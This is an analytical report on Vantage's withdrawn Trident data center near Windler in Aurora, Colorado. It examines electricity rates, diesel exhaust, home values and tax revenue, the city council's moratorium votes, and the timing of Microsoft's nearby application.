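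In November 2025, Colorado's Public Utilities Commission, which approves Xcel's rates and major investments, found it persuasive that data centers without firm commitments "could significantly increase rates for existing customers" (*JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary*, 2025). The commission ordered protections that apply to any new customer of 50 megawatts or more. Xcel had proposed a threshold of 100.

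The commission had reason to doubt the forecasts. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that during one six-month period, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests totaling 4,000 megawatts, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500. Xcel had asked to add as much as 14,000 megawatts of generation for $22 billion, and the commission approved about 6,000.

Xcel responded in April 2026 by filing a large-load tariff, a special set of rates and contract terms. A customer would have to sign for 15 years and pay for the power plants and lines built to serve it. It would owe a minimum monthly bill based on 80% of the capacity it reserved, even if it used less. If it left early, it would owe all the remaining minimum bills. Xcel itself warned that data centers could raise household bills without such rules, according to The Denver Gazette's *Xcel moves to block data centers from sticking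 families*. This warning is hard to reconcile with Steele's unqualified statement five months later, because the commission had not yet approved the tariff, as far as the public record shows. In October, an advocacy guide, the *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026), was still helping people submit comments.

Consumer advocates mostly welcomed the plan. Joseph Pereira, who directs the state office that represents small utility customers, called it a good framework. In August, the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, a nonprofit, was more critical. Its witness argued in *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* (Fieldman, 2026) that households could still end up paying part of the cost.

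Much of Fieldman's testimony concerns customers who reserve a lot of capacity and later reduce it. They must give 24 months' notice and pay a fee equal to the drop in their minimum bill multiplied by the months left. Fieldman objects that their subsequent bills and exit fees are then based on the lower amount, even though Xcel has already built for the higher one.

But the fee, as Fieldman describes it, seems to keep the guaranteed total the same. Suppose a customer has 100 months left and a minimum bill of $2 million a month, so it owes at least $200 million. If it halves its capacity, it pays a fee of $100 million, and its new minimum bills add up to another $100 million. The larger gaps are probably that the minimum bill covers only 80% of reserved capacity, and that the contract can end after 15 years while power lines last for decades.

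Fieldman's other main point is stronger. In one scenario that Xcel itself modeled, with 2,000 megawatts of large customers, transmission upgrades cost about $124 million a year, while standard transmission charges bring in about $95 million. Data centers would not cover the cost of the upgrades in that scenario, even if no customer cut back. Spread evenly over Xcel's 1.6 million customers, the $29 million shortfall would come to about $18 a year each. This is one of four scenarios, at least one of the others may show a surplus, and the commission could still close the gap.

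In 2023 Xcel proposed a discounted rate for the QTS campus in Aurora that would have exempted it from a charge for transmission investments. A financial analyst at the state's consumer advocate office called the discount "excessive" and said it would likely leave other customers covering some of the costs. QTS was paying for $28 million of its own high-voltage lines, so there were reasonable arguments for and against the discount. It isn't clear what rate the commission finally approved.

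There is also a reasonable argument that data centers can lower rates. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a big new customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to pay, as Xcel's chief executive, Bob Frenzel, has said. Montalbano, in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, warns that if the tariff's terms are too strict, data centers will bypass the grid and households could pay more. But any savings depend on the customer arriving, staying and paying in full, which the tariff is meant to ensure.

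Steele's statement describes what the tariff is meant to achieve, but the commission's findings don't support it as a general fact. Whether it held for Trident would have depended on how much capacity Vantage reserved and on what terms. At 115 megawatts, Trident would have been well above the 50-megawatt threshold.

### Diesel exhaust

In published comments, Aurora residents have focused more on water and bills than on exhaust. Complaints about exhaust are better documented in Elyria-Swansea, a north Denver neighborhood where CoreSite is building a data center beside future affordable housing for older people. Planning documents show 14 diesel generators there, according to CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025). Colorado Newsline's *As states spend millions to woo data centers* (2026) describes them as about the size of shipping containers and just yards from the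 housing.

More than 200 neighbors signed a proposal asking CoreSite to measure its pollution and disclose its energy and water needs. Their area already has more toxic air pollution than 93% of the state's census tracts, News From The States reported, so they had particular reason to object to more. That argument about existing pollution doesn't necessarily apply to Windler.

Operators test their generators even when the grid is working, to make sure they will start. Monthly tests are normal and produce noise and exhaust, as Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026) noted about a project in Colorado Springs. Colorado requires permits for the generators. Grassmick told Aurora residents that QTS has to report every use to the state, which also limits how often and how long the generators may run. Federal rules generally allow an emergency engine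 to run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit during an outage.

Trident might have had dozens of generators. CoreSite's three-building campus has a planned total of 60 megawatts, so if the first building accounts for a third of that, its 14 generators back up about 20 megawatts. At the same ratio, Trident's 115 megawatts would require about 80 generators, or perhaps half as many if Vantage used larger ones. Testing 80 generators one at a time, for half an hour each, would make 40 hours of engine noise a month. Testing them all together would take half an hour but be much louder and release the exhaust all at once. A neighbor would want to know which schedule Vantage intended, and whether the tests would avoid evenings and days with bad air.

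Diesel exhaust is harmful. It contains fine particles that can damage the lungs and heart, and nitrogen oxides that help form ozone, which already exceeds federal limits in the Denver area. How much exhaust the neighbors would breathe is uncertain. A few hours of testing a month, several hundred feet away, is very different from living beside a highway, but a multiday power failure could be much worse. The Federation of American Scientists wants continuous air monitoring at the edge of data center sites because such estimates are a poor substitute for measurements. The federation also says that data centers become permanent heat islands, but its memo gives no temperature readings to support this.

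### Home values

In Utah, Teresa Sorensen told KSL that the Aligned campus had reduced the value of her retirement home and that she couldn't sell it. She may well be right, but one owner's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of a data center from that of mortgage rates or an unrealistic asking price.

There is little evidence to weigh against such accounts. Sentinel Colorado's summary of Wiles's town hall includes official answers on water, power, pollution and taxes, but none on home values. There also seems to be no study of home prices around Aurora's existing data centers. The best indirect evidence is a POLITICO poll from January 2026, in which only 37% of respondents said they would support building data centers within three miles of their home. Support for a power plant was about the same, at 36%. A seller near a data center would probably have fewer interested buyers,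 but people often pay full price for a house near something they tell pollsters they dislike.

A proper test would compare the sale prices of nearby houses with those of similar houses a few miles away, before and after the public learned of the project. This would be difficult in Windler. Builders there are still selling new houses, and when demand weakens they often offer cheaper mortgages or free upgrades instead of cutting the listed price. Much of that would not appear in sales records. Vantage also withdrew within about two months of the first big protest, which left few sales to study.

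The residents' fear was therefore plausible but unproven. A 5% drop in the value of a $500,000 house would cost the owner $25,000, far more than any likely increase in electricity bills.

### The case for building

Construction work was the supporters' clearest gain. In a November 8 op-ed about data centers, *Skilled union workers deserve a seat at the table*, Alvino (2026), the business manager of Sheet Metal Workers Local 9, wrote, "The people who build them are our neighbors, and their voices matter too." Sheet metal workers make and install ventilation ducts, so a large data center can mean a lot of work for them. Sentinel Colorado filed the op-ed under Trident and under several union locals besides Local 9, including one that represents construction laborers.

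The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 17 proposed data centers in Colorado would create almost 28,700 construction jobs over ten years, or about 1,700 per data center. Nearly every job in the building trades ends when the project is finished, and workers need new projects to have a steady career, so the common criticism that these jobs are temporary is unfair.

Permanent jobs are a much weaker argument. The federation estimates that a 100-megawatt data center creates 43 of them, many in security and cleaning. Melito (2026) reports in *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center* that a data center in nearby Parker will receive a $19 million tax rebate over 35 years and is expected to create only 16 jobs. That is nearly $1.2 million per job, although this is a harsh way to judge the deal because a data center contributes to local government mainly through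 the tax on its buildings and equipment.

Data centers can contribute substantial tax revenue. The QTS site in Aurora paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026, part of which went to public schools. Yuriy Gorlov of the Aurora Economic Development Council argued in 2023 that a data center generates a lot of taxes while using few city services. His argument is fair, since a building with a few dozen employees adds no schoolchildren and little traffic, while houses on the same acreage would add students and more cars.

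The total for a new project is harder to predict. The federation expects the 17 proposed data centers to generate $144 million in tax revenue over ten years, or less than $900,000 a year each on average. QTS alone paid five times that in property tax, so the estimate is probably too low or leaves out some taxes.

Incentives reduce the benefit. Aurora agreed to return 40% to 60% of QTS's sales and use taxes, up to a cap of about $19 million. If QTS reaches the cap, the city will have kept roughly $13 million to $28 million, depending on the rebate rate. The merit of the deal depends on whether QTS would have come without the rebate. Gorlov said tax breaks helped "to get them in the door", but a QTS executive told the utilities commission that the low electric rate was critical.

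Harford (2026), in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*, reported that in November the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers. Alison Coombs pointed out that the council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive that comes before it. Still, under a ban, developers could no longer hope to negotiate an incentive.

Wiles wanted the city to require a cost-benefit analysis for each data center, weighing its economic benefits against its demands for water, energy and infrastructure. Much of the tax revenue from Trident would have depended on the value of the computers inside, and therefore on a tenant that nobody had named.

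Most of these benefits didn't depend on building beside Windler. Sheet metal workers could do the same work at a site several miles away, and the city could collect similar taxes there if it was still in Aurora. Noise, exhaust and any loss in home values would fall sharply with distance. Wiles said Aurora had plenty of industrial and warehouse land and didn't need to put data centers next to neighborhoods. Vantage might have answered that another site would cost more or take longer to get power, which would have been a reasonable objection if supported by figures.

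## How did the campaign unfold, and why did Vantage decide to move?

Vantage was looking for another site less than four weeks after the first big protest, although the council had passed nothing that could stop Trident. Pressure from the neighbors was probably the main reason. The proposed moratorium also mattered, but it was a greater threat to any replacement site in Aurora, which would need a new application, than to the Windler project, which was already under review.

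### The town hall and the August votes

Some residents were asking for a moratorium before any visible campaign against Trident began. Wiles called the June 29 town hall after receiving numerous emails urging a moratorium, because she wanted to hear from the public before proposing restrictions. She told Denver7 "we don't want to hear a year from now" that people had no chance to speak, but Trident's neighbors were making a similar complaint three months later.

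Trident may have been one of the five data centers that the city said in June were already in the development process, though it isn't clear whether anyone named it at the town hall. Batchelor told the crowd that Aurora already limited where data centers could go. Wiles was studying other cities' rules, including the strict ones in Aurora, Illinois. Axios reported that she expected the discussion to turn to possible rule changes by the end of the summer.

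On August 10 the council considered two competing resolutions. Wiles's would have paused new applications while the city wrote rules on where data centers could go, how far they had to be from homes, and when they needed a special or conditional use permit. Council Member Curtis Gardner's narrower alternative included no pause. It called for a ban on evaporative cooling and for setbacks and landscape buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments, and it let the city manager recommend other rules. Both resolutions covered only future projects or new applications, so neither would have stopped a data center already under review.

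| Council member | Wiles's resolution (failed 6–5) | Gardner's resolution (passed 7–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson | No | Yes |
| Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina, Amy Wiles | Yes | No |
| Gianina Horton | Yes | Yes |
| Mayor Mike Coffman | No | Yes |

Sentinel Colorado named the members who opposed each resolution. The other votes in the table follow by elimination, because each resolution received eleven votes in total, which accounts for all ten council members and the mayor. Horton was the only person to support both resolutions.

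Some members who voted against Wiles said data centers bring the city a lot of revenue and that they didn't want to drive business away. Batchelor put that revenue at more than $24 million. Wiles replied that her resolution was not anti-business and that she wanted to "get things right before we get too far down the road". The residents who spoke at the meeting supported her broader rules, though one resident, Makenna Green, told Denver7 she preferred a more measured approach.

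Denver7 and The Center Square reported that Wiles's pause would have lasted six months, while Sentinel Colorado called it indefinite. Sentinel Colorado is probably right, because its account also explains the confusion. The council removed a separate plan for a six-month moratorium from the agenda at the start of the meeting, but some residents still praised that plan in their comments. The text of the two measures would show which account is correct. Sentinel Colorado also reported that Wiles wanted to ban closed-loop cooling, but she more likely wanted to ban evaporative cooling, as Gardner did.

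Mayor Coffman broke the tie in favor of the narrower resolution, which he said he chose for its 30-day timeline, though the city manager had 35 days to return with recommendations. There is less reason to support a pause when new rules are expected within weeks, but that argument gets weaker if the rules don't arrive.

### A cooling ban without a setback

In late August, the council was already divided over whether large data centers should face stricter rules than small ones. Denver7 reported that Coffman told members, "I fail to see why we wouldn't want different standards for different sizes."

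The city manager's 35 days ran out on September 14. By the next morning, Sentinel Colorado had reported that the council had banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but was still divided over setbacks from homes. Setbacks mattered more to the people around Windler because they would have addressed their main concern, how close the building would be, whereas existing city standards already discouraged heavy water use.

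By then some of them were already organizing. Sentinel Colorado illustrated that September report with a picture labeled as opposition to Trident from Green Valley Ranch and the Reserve. The campaign therefore began before the protest two weeks later, though that protest may have been the first time many council members had to face it.

How residents found out about Trident is less clear. In late August, Timothy Elkins asked why the city was "planning a new data center" during a drought, and Jeffrey McFarland said that few people in Aurora would gain from "this data center". They may have meant Trident, or they may have been speaking loosely about data centers in general. Most of the neighbors probably learned of the project between the June town hall and mid-September. They could have heard through a mailed notice, a news story or a neighbor's social media post.

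### The September protest and the mayor's reversal

The neighbors announced that they would fill the council chamber on September 28. No public hearing was scheduled on the site plan, so public comment at a regular council meeting was one of the few ways to confront elected officials in person and on the record.

Harford, who covered the dispute for Sentinel Colorado, quoted a speaker who talked about betrayal and focused on retirement rather than water or electricity. This was a personal appeal to council members, who would also retire one day. It was harder to answer than a complaint about water, for which the city had figures ready.

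Coffman changed his position within a week. On October 5 he said he wanted to halt Trident despite the risk that Vantage would sue. This went further than reviving Wiles's August resolution. A pause on new applications would have given Vantage little to sue over, so the mayor must have been considering a measure that applied to Trident itself.

Harford linked the reversal to the public backlash, and the timing supports that. But Coffman had said in August that he opposed a pause because the city would produce rules quickly, and three weeks after the deadline it still had no setback requirement. He could sincerely have changed his mind for that reason alone. Probably both mattered, and the backlash explains why he reversed himself that week.

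By October 15, Mayor Coffman had called a special council meeting to reconsider a data center moratorium, according to Harford (2026), in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*. Four days later he canceled it because he didn't have enough support on the council. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," he said, as quoted by Harford (2026), in *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*.

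This is puzzling because the August votes suggest that Coffman should have had enough votes. Five members had supported Wiles's pause and five had opposed it, and Coffman had cast the sixth vote against. If nobody else had changed sides, his switch would have turned the 6–5 defeat into a 6–5 victory.

Several things could explain why the mayor's change of mind didn't settle the matter. One or more of the August supporters might have been unable to attend, or might have objected to a moratorium that covered a pending project and invited a lawsuit. A simple majority also might not have been enough. The August measure was a resolution, but a binding halt would more likely take an ordinance, meaning a local law. An ordinary ordinance normally needs two separate votes, which would give a developer time to react. Cities can often pass an emergency ordinance in one vote, but many require a larger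 majority for it. In Colorado towns and cities without their own charters, state law sets that majority at three-quarters of the governing body. Aurora has its own charter and so its own rule, but it may have a similar requirement.

### Vantage asks the city to wait

By October 22 Vantage was looking for a new site, and it asked Aurora to delay both the moratorium and the new regulations during the search. Coffman refused to support any delay. It is not immediately obvious why Vantage would care what rules the city adopted afterward if it was going to leave Windler.

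Vantage probably wanted to stay in Aurora. Its Windler application had a good deal of legal protection from later rules, but an application for a new site would have none. If the council had passed a citywide moratorium on November 1 that applied only to new applications, Vantage could have kept pursuing the Windler site next to the houses. It could not have filed plans for a better site until the moratorium ended, so it would have had a reason to stay where the neighbors didn't want it.

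A less charitable reading is that Vantage made the request to buy time. It had made no binding promise to leave, and its application was still open. If the city had waited and the search had failed, Vantage would still have had the Windler site, and possibly an approved plan with vested rights. Residents who distrusted the company had good reason to oppose an open-ended delay. A safer deal would have required Vantage to withdraw its application first, in exchange for a written exemption for a specific site far from homes.

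Both readings could be true. A developer can sincerely want to move and still want to keep its original site in case the move falls through.

On October 26, four days after news of the request, the council rejected a moratorium. Residents called out "shame", and neighbors cheered when Gary Zimmerman told the council it had failed them, Harford reported. Members may have voted no because they worried about losing business, as in August, or because they wanted Vantage to be able to relocate. The second group would in effect have been voting for what the neighbors wanted, though that would have been hard to explain to angry residents. There is no good evidence on how large either group was.

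### The November proposals

Coffman tried again to pass a data center moratorium in early November. On November 6, Harford (2026), in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*, reported on this effort, along with calls for more regulations and a ban on tax breaks for data centers. By the morning of November 10, the tax proposal had advanced but the moratorium had failed again.

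The ban on tax breaks had little to do with the neighbors' main complaint, which was noise. It could still have affected Vantage's plans by making any site in Aurora less profitable, including a replacement for Windler. Coombs, who had supported Wiles's pause in August, noted that the council already votes on such incentives. Voting against tax breaks is also easier for a member who doesn't want to seem hostile to development, because it doesn't block any particular project.

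By November 18 the council was preparing to vote on yet another moratorium and on what Sentinel Colorado called a "Trident relocation rule". The rule seems much more likely to have been meant to help Vantage move than to force it to, because a city would have trouble ordering a developer with a pending application to build somewhere else. It could more easily exempt a relocated Trident from the moratorium, or promise to review the new site under the old rules.

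If so, the rule would have solved the problem Vantage raised in October by letting the council pause other data centers without preventing this one from moving away from Windler. It is unclear whether members adopted the rule, dropped it when Vantage withdrew, or made it part of the moratorium.

The moratorium passed on November 23. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, according to Harford. He spoke as though Trident was finished, which fits with the city learning that same night that Vantage had pulled out of the 48th Avenue site. So the vote can't have driven Vantage away, although the company surely knew it was coming.

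### What the new rules cover

The measures apply to different projects, and some of them are not final.

| Measure | What it does | Which projects it affects | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling ban | Prohibits the cooling method that uses the most water | Future data centers | Passed in September |
| Tax-incentive ban | Ends city tax breaks for data centers | Probably new agreements only | Advanced in November |
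| Moratorium | Pauses new data centers through September 2027 | Most of the city, with Microsoft's application still in review | Passed November 23 |
| 750-foot rule | Bans data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land and requires conditional use approval out to half a mile | New applications, unless the council reaches further | Due before the council on December 7 |

The moratorium gives the city time to write rules for data centers but sets no requirements for operators itself. The Denver Focal described it as a pause on new data center construction, but it probably doesn't halt work on the QTS campus, which the city approved years ago. It's harder to tell whether it stops projects that have filed an application but haven't been approved, the best known of which is Microsoft's.

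The council may adopt more rules. The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws* (November 25, 2026) reported that members were expected to consider standards for disclosing and offsetting energy and water use, and for the benefits a developer should provide to the community. It also reported that officials had announced no timeline. The 750-foot rule was on its way to a vote within two weeks, so either the council moved quickly or the article missed work already under way.

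The effect of the 750-foot rule on Trident would have depended on how much of the site bordered residentially zoned land. On a square lot about 2,170 feet on each side, with residential land along one edge only, the rule would have left about 71 acres for the buildings, which is plenty for two buildings covering 10 acres. With residential land on all four sides, it would have left a square in the middle about 670 feet across, or just over 10 acres. The buildings would have filled nearly all of that, so the design as filed almost certainly wouldn't have fit.

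This assumes that the city measures from the data center building. If it measured from the edge of the developer's lot, a single adjoining residential parcel would rule out the whole site. A rule that covers only "residentially zoned" land could also miss people in new communities, where houses are often built on land zoned for a mix of uses. These definitions may matter more to the neighbors than whether the number is 750 or 1,000.

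### How Vantage gave up the site

Mark Freeman gave Vantage's only quoted statement on the subject, a denial: "No decision has been made to relocate the project." *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Vantage Data Centers to Invest $2 Billion* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) lists Freeman as the company's media contact, so he was most likely speaking as a spokesman, not as the executive in charge of Trident.

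Sentinel Colorado published the sentence on November 18, five days before the withdrawal, but Harford had already quoted it on November 6. The later story may have reused the quote, in which case it is little evidence of Vantage's plans in mid-November. The decision may therefore have been less sudden than the November 18 story makes it look. Freeman's statement was also consistent with an active search, since a company can spend weeks negotiating for new land and still truthfully say it hasn't decided to move.

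After November 23 the accounts agree that Vantage was leaving, but they use different words for what it had done:

- Citing 9News, The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) said on November 24 that the company had withdrawn its proposal for the site.
- Five days later The Denver Focal said that Vantage "had agreed to relocate", while Tara Miller of Join Unite said that it "had decided to move".
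- On December 1 Harford reported that Vantage had abandoned the site because of community concerns about nearby neighborhoods.

"Agreed" would imply a deal with somebody, presumably the city or the developer of Windler, but one verb in an unsigned article is weak evidence of a deal. The same outlet reported on November 24 that Trident's location and size were not immediately available, although Baxtel had listed both, so the outlet's reporters may not have been close to the negotiations.

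It is also unclear whether Vantage formally withdrew its application. A company can announce that it is leaving a site without asking the planning department in writing to close the case. If the replacement site fell through, Vantage could try to revive an open application and argue that neither the moratorium nor a setback applied to it. A written withdrawal in the city's file would give the neighbors more protection.

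The data center directory Baxtel lists both the 108-acre lot and the nearby 35-acre parcel as Vantage's, but the listing doesn't show whether the company owned them or only had an option to buy. Developers often sign contracts that let them walk away if they don't get approval. If Vantage bought the land outright, it could sell it to another data center company, hold it until the moratorium ends, or use it for something else. If it had only an option, control would probably go back to the seller. The deeds recorded in Adams County would show who owns the land.

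Vantage has not publicly named a new site. The best clue, though a weak one, is that Sentinel Colorado filed its November 18 story about the relocation rule under Powhaton Road, a north-south road east of Windler on the less developed side of E-470. Vantage may have been looking there, or the road may just mark the edge of an area the council was discussing. A site there would suit a company that wanted to stay in eastern Aurora. The moratorium covers most of the city rather than all of it, so it could leave this area exempt, but the city may have left a gap for an unrelated reason, such as land near the airport.

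### Why it moved

Vantage was already scouting for another site by October 22. At that point the council had not passed a moratorium or a setback, the mayor had just canceled a meeting for lack of votes, and the Trident relocation rule had not come up for a vote. None of these measures was in effect when the search began, although the threat of them might have prompted it. An offer to make relocation easier could have helped Vantage finish the move, but it came too late to have prompted the search unless officials made it privately in early October.

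The protest and the mayor's reversal both came before October 22, when news broke that Vantage was looking elsewhere, only 24 days after the September 28 meeting. Large companies rarely reconsider a 108-acre project that fast without a reason, and there is no sign that Vantage had been planning to leave before the neighbors objected. Harford's account in December also gives community concerns as the reason. That explanation could make Vantage look good even if it had another motive, such as failing to find a tenant, but it fits the dates better than any other explanation.

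The protest probably worked in part through the mayor. Angry residents alone can't block a site plan that meets the code, as opponents of Project Taurus learned in Colorado Springs. A mayor who says he will accept a lawsuit, however, creates a risk of delay. Vantage would probably have won such a case, but it could have taken a year or more, and Trident was planned for 2028. A wholesale landlord has to tell its tenants when their building will be ready, and a tenant with other sites to choose from has little reason to wait for one that is tied up in court.

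This makes it hard to separate political pressure from commercial reasons, since the opposition mattered to Vantage largely because it threatened to delay the project and make it more expensive. A purely commercial explanation, such as losing a tenant or learning that Xcel couldn't supply enough power, would require the timing to be a coincidence. It would also fit poorly with the request to hold off on new rules, which suggests that Vantage still wanted to build in Aurora. This argument is weaker if Trident had no tenant, because the project would then have been much cheaper to move, and nobody outside the company knows whether it had one.

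The threat of new rules gave Vantage a reason to settle the dispute quickly, since it was a sign that the city was becoming less friendly. But a moratorium without an exemption would have made relocating within Aurora harder. The moratorium's repeated failures in October and November, which the neighbors experienced as defeats, may have kept that option open. Had Coffman won his vote in October, Vantage might have decided that its pending application at Windler was the only one it would get, and fought for it.

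The roles of residents and officials are clearer than Join Unite's role as an organization. People who wrote to Wiles before June secured the town hall, and Wiles turned their request into the first proposal for a pause. Gardner sponsored the resolution that led to the cooling ban. The neighbors who filled the chamber in September changed the politics. After that, Coffman spent seven weeks trying to get a moratorium through a reluctant council. Join Unite may have organized a good part of the turnout, but it appears by name in published accounts only after Vantage had decided to leave.

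## What is Microsoft's application near 56th Avenue and E-470, and was its timing suspicious?

Microsoft has applied to build a data center near 56th Avenue and E-470, about a mile north of the Trident site. The city began a review cycle for it on November 23, hours before the council passed the moratorium. The timing looks suspicious but is probably a coincidence, because Microsoft had applied in October and the cycle began on the first working day after the company sent in a revision. Months of debate about a moratorium may have led Microsoft to apply sooner than planned, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and doing so would have been legal. The application was still under review in early December, and the moratorium didn't appear to stop it.

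### One building or four?

Published figures for the size of the project differ by a factor of four. On November 29, The Denver Focal reported about 385,000 square feet, less than half the size of Trident. Eight days later it reported 1.5 million square feet, nearly twice the size of Trident, citing plans submitted to the city but not explaining the change.

Both figures could be right, because four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million. The smaller number may describe the first building and the larger one the whole campus, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic. Microsoft could also have enlarged the project in its revision, or one of the figures could be a mistake.

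Microsoft owns the land and probably bought it more than four years before the moratorium. CoStar News' *Microsoft's Big Denver Land Deal Is Latest Sign of Tech Industry Push* reported on March 31, 2022, that the company had bought about 260 acres near Denver's airport. Bisnow's *Available Land, Plentiful Power Drawing Data Center Developers To Metro Denver* gives 264 acres and a price of more than $64 million, or about $242,000 an acre. According to Baxtel, the land lies directly south of Denali Logistics Park, an industrial development northeast of 60th Avenue and E-470. Numbered avenues in this area run eight to the mile, so 56th is half a mile south of 60th. None of these sources mentions the 2026 application, but this is probably the same land, since Microsoft is unlikely to own two large tracts at the same corner.

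If this is the right land, the project would use only a small part of it. Even 1.5 million square feet of single-story buildings would cover about 34 of the 260 acres. Roads, a substation and drainage would take up more land, but Microsoft would still have plenty of room to expand.

The site's zoning is less certain. Gary Zimmerman, the resident who had fought Trident, told The Denver Focal that the site was "literally across the street from an area that's zoned residential" and that the entire area was residential. He most likely meant the area around the site, since Aurora doesn't list residential zones among those that allow data centers.

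An older city decision may help settle the question. In March 2022 the planning commission approved changes to the Fulenwider master plan for land north of 56th Avenue, between Picadilly Road and the line of Harvest Road (City of Aurora, *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes*, 2022). Baxtel names LC Fulenwider as the previous owner of Microsoft's land, so the plan may well cover that land. If so, the plan should show which uses the city expected there, and the city couldn't approve a site plan that conflicted with it.

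The news coverage gives no power capacity for the project. Another Microsoft plan is a better comparison than the Texas data center used earlier to estimate Trident's demand. Baxtel reported that in October 2026 Microsoft filed for a three-building campus in Rome, Georgia, with 1,659,000 square feet and 422 megawatts. That is nearly twice as much power per square foot as the Texas data center.

| Power density | 385,000 square feet | 1.5 million square feet |
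|---|---|---|
| Same as the Texas data center | 51 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Same as Microsoft's Georgia campus | 98 megawatts | 382 megawatts |

The Georgia figures are probably closer, because they come from the same company and the same year. On that basis, the full campus would need about twice as much power as the 177-megawatt QTS campus elsewhere in Aurora. Even a single building would probably exceed 50 megawatts, the size at which state regulators' protections for other Xcel customers take effect.

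The cooling design isn't public either, but the neighbors may be better protected than they were with Trident, because the council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers in September and Microsoft applied in October. If the ban was already in effect at that point, it applies to this project under the same state law that shields the company from later rules. Aurora ordinances don't necessarily take effect on the day of the vote, so the ban may not have been in effect when Microsoft applied.

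The coverage also leaves out several facts that neighbors would want, including the number of generators, the distance from the equipment to the nearest home, and the opening date. Some may be in the documents on the city's website.

### The order of events

| Date | Microsoft | The council |
|---|---|---|
| By March 31, 2022 | Buys about 260 acres near the airport | |
| August 10, 2026 | | Rejects a pause on new applications, 6–5 |
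| October | Files its application and a subdivision plat | Rejects a moratorium on October 26 |
| November 18 | | News that another moratorium is coming to a vote |
| November 20 | Revises its application | |
| November 23 | Review cycle begins | Passes the moratorium |

The city already had Microsoft's application about a month before Vantage gave up the 48th Avenue site, so the application was not a response to Vantage's departure. But residents only learned of it around the time they were celebrating that departure, and to them it must have looked as if one data center had replaced another.

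The exact filing date in October would be useful to know because the politics changed during the month. Mayor Coffman had not yet turned against Trident on October 2, but by October 16 he had called a special meeting, which was still on the calendar, and a citywide moratorium seemed imminent.

### What a processing start date is

The November 23 date comes from a city letter that set the "processing start date" for the review cycle. Aurora doesn't seem to define the term publicly, but it most likely means the day staff start work on a round of review. Cities usually review large projects in rounds. The developer submits drawings, staff send back comments, and the developer revises and resubmits the drawings. The city sets the start date, but the developer influences it by choosing when to submit.

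November 20 was a Friday, so the city began the cycle on the next working day, Monday, November 23. The council meets on Mondays and was taking up a moratorium about every two weeks, so almost any step in Microsoft's review that fall would have come shortly before a vote.

Residents could still ask whether staff did Microsoft a favor by starting so quickly. They could check by comparing the letter with those for other projects and finding out when staff wrote it. Starting the cycle on the next working day would need an explanation if Aurora normally takes a week or two, but not if that is its usual practice.

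A favor of this kind would probably have made little legal difference, because Microsoft's protection depends on when it submitted a substantially complete application. Microsoft did so before the moratorium, either in October, if its first filing was substantially complete, or on November 20, if the revision supplied something essential that had been missing.

Microsoft's position would be weaker if the application was still missing something essential on November 23, or if the October filing was only a plat. A plat mostly shows lot lines, and a court might doubt that it protects a particular use such as a data center. The coverage mentions both an "application" and a plat, and Dan Bergander of Join Unite spoke of a site plan, so there are probably two filings. The city's case file would show what each contained and when staff accepted it.

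### Did Microsoft rush to beat the rules?

The best argument that the timing was suspicious is that the land had sat unused since 2022. Microsoft could have applied at any time in the next four years, but it did so two months after a pause on data centers failed by a single vote. Any competent land use lawyer would have told the company to file before the council changed its mind. The timing of the revision also looks suspicious, because it came two days after Sentinel Colorado reported that another moratorium was coming to a vote.

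But a company can't design a large data center in two days, and would struggle to do it in two months. A site plan normally depends on surveys and on studies of drainage, traffic and utilities, and arranging the power supply often takes longer than the design. So the August vote could have led Microsoft to file earlier, but it probably wasn't the reason for the project. Bisnow described the land purchase as a sign of data center development in Colorado years before Aurora debated a moratorium.

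Microsoft was also filing plans elsewhere. It applied for the Georgia campus on October 20, the same month as the Aurora project. In May, Microsoft said in its *Cheyenne datacenter expansion update* (2026) that it had applied for two more expansion areas in Cheyenne, Wyoming. A moratorium in Aurora can't explain the Georgia or Cheyenne applications. Baxtel reported that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% in the quarter that ended in September, which gave the company a commercial reason to build in many places at once.

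Better evidence would come mostly from documents that the city, Microsoft or Xcel already has:

| Evidence | Would suggest a rush | Would suggest an ordinary schedule | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting with city planners | After the August vote | Before the summer | No date |
| October filing | Major studies missing | Full drawings and studies | The month |
| November 20 revision | Sent before staff had commented | Answered staff comments | The date |
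| Request to Xcel for power | None, or very recent | A year or more old | Nothing |
| Microsoft's plans elsewhere | No similar filings | Similar filings in the same period | Filings in Georgia and Wyoming |

The first meeting with planners may be the easiest of these to find. Aurora holds pre-application meetings with developers, and those who want a rezoning or a conditional use must first attend a separate zoning inquiry meeting. The theory of a rush would look weak if Microsoft first met planners in, say, early 2026, and much stronger if they first met in late August. A zoning inquiry would also suggest that the project needs a conditional use, in which case neighbors would get a public hearing.

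On current evidence, Microsoft was probably planning a data center here anyway and may have filed weeks or months early because of the debate. Filing early is a normal reaction to an expected rule and isn't deceptive, although it can leave neighbors feeling tricked.

Something similar happened in Seattle, where two data center projects reportedly entered review shortly before the city's 2026 moratorium took effect. Washington law also protects complete building permit applications from later rule changes, so developers there have the same reason to file early. Seattle DJC's *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (October 8, 2026) covered Digital Realty's plan for a downtown block, though it isn't clear whether this was one of the two projects. That plan was due to have a public meeting, but Aurora may not hold one for Microsoft's if the planning director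 can approve the site plan.

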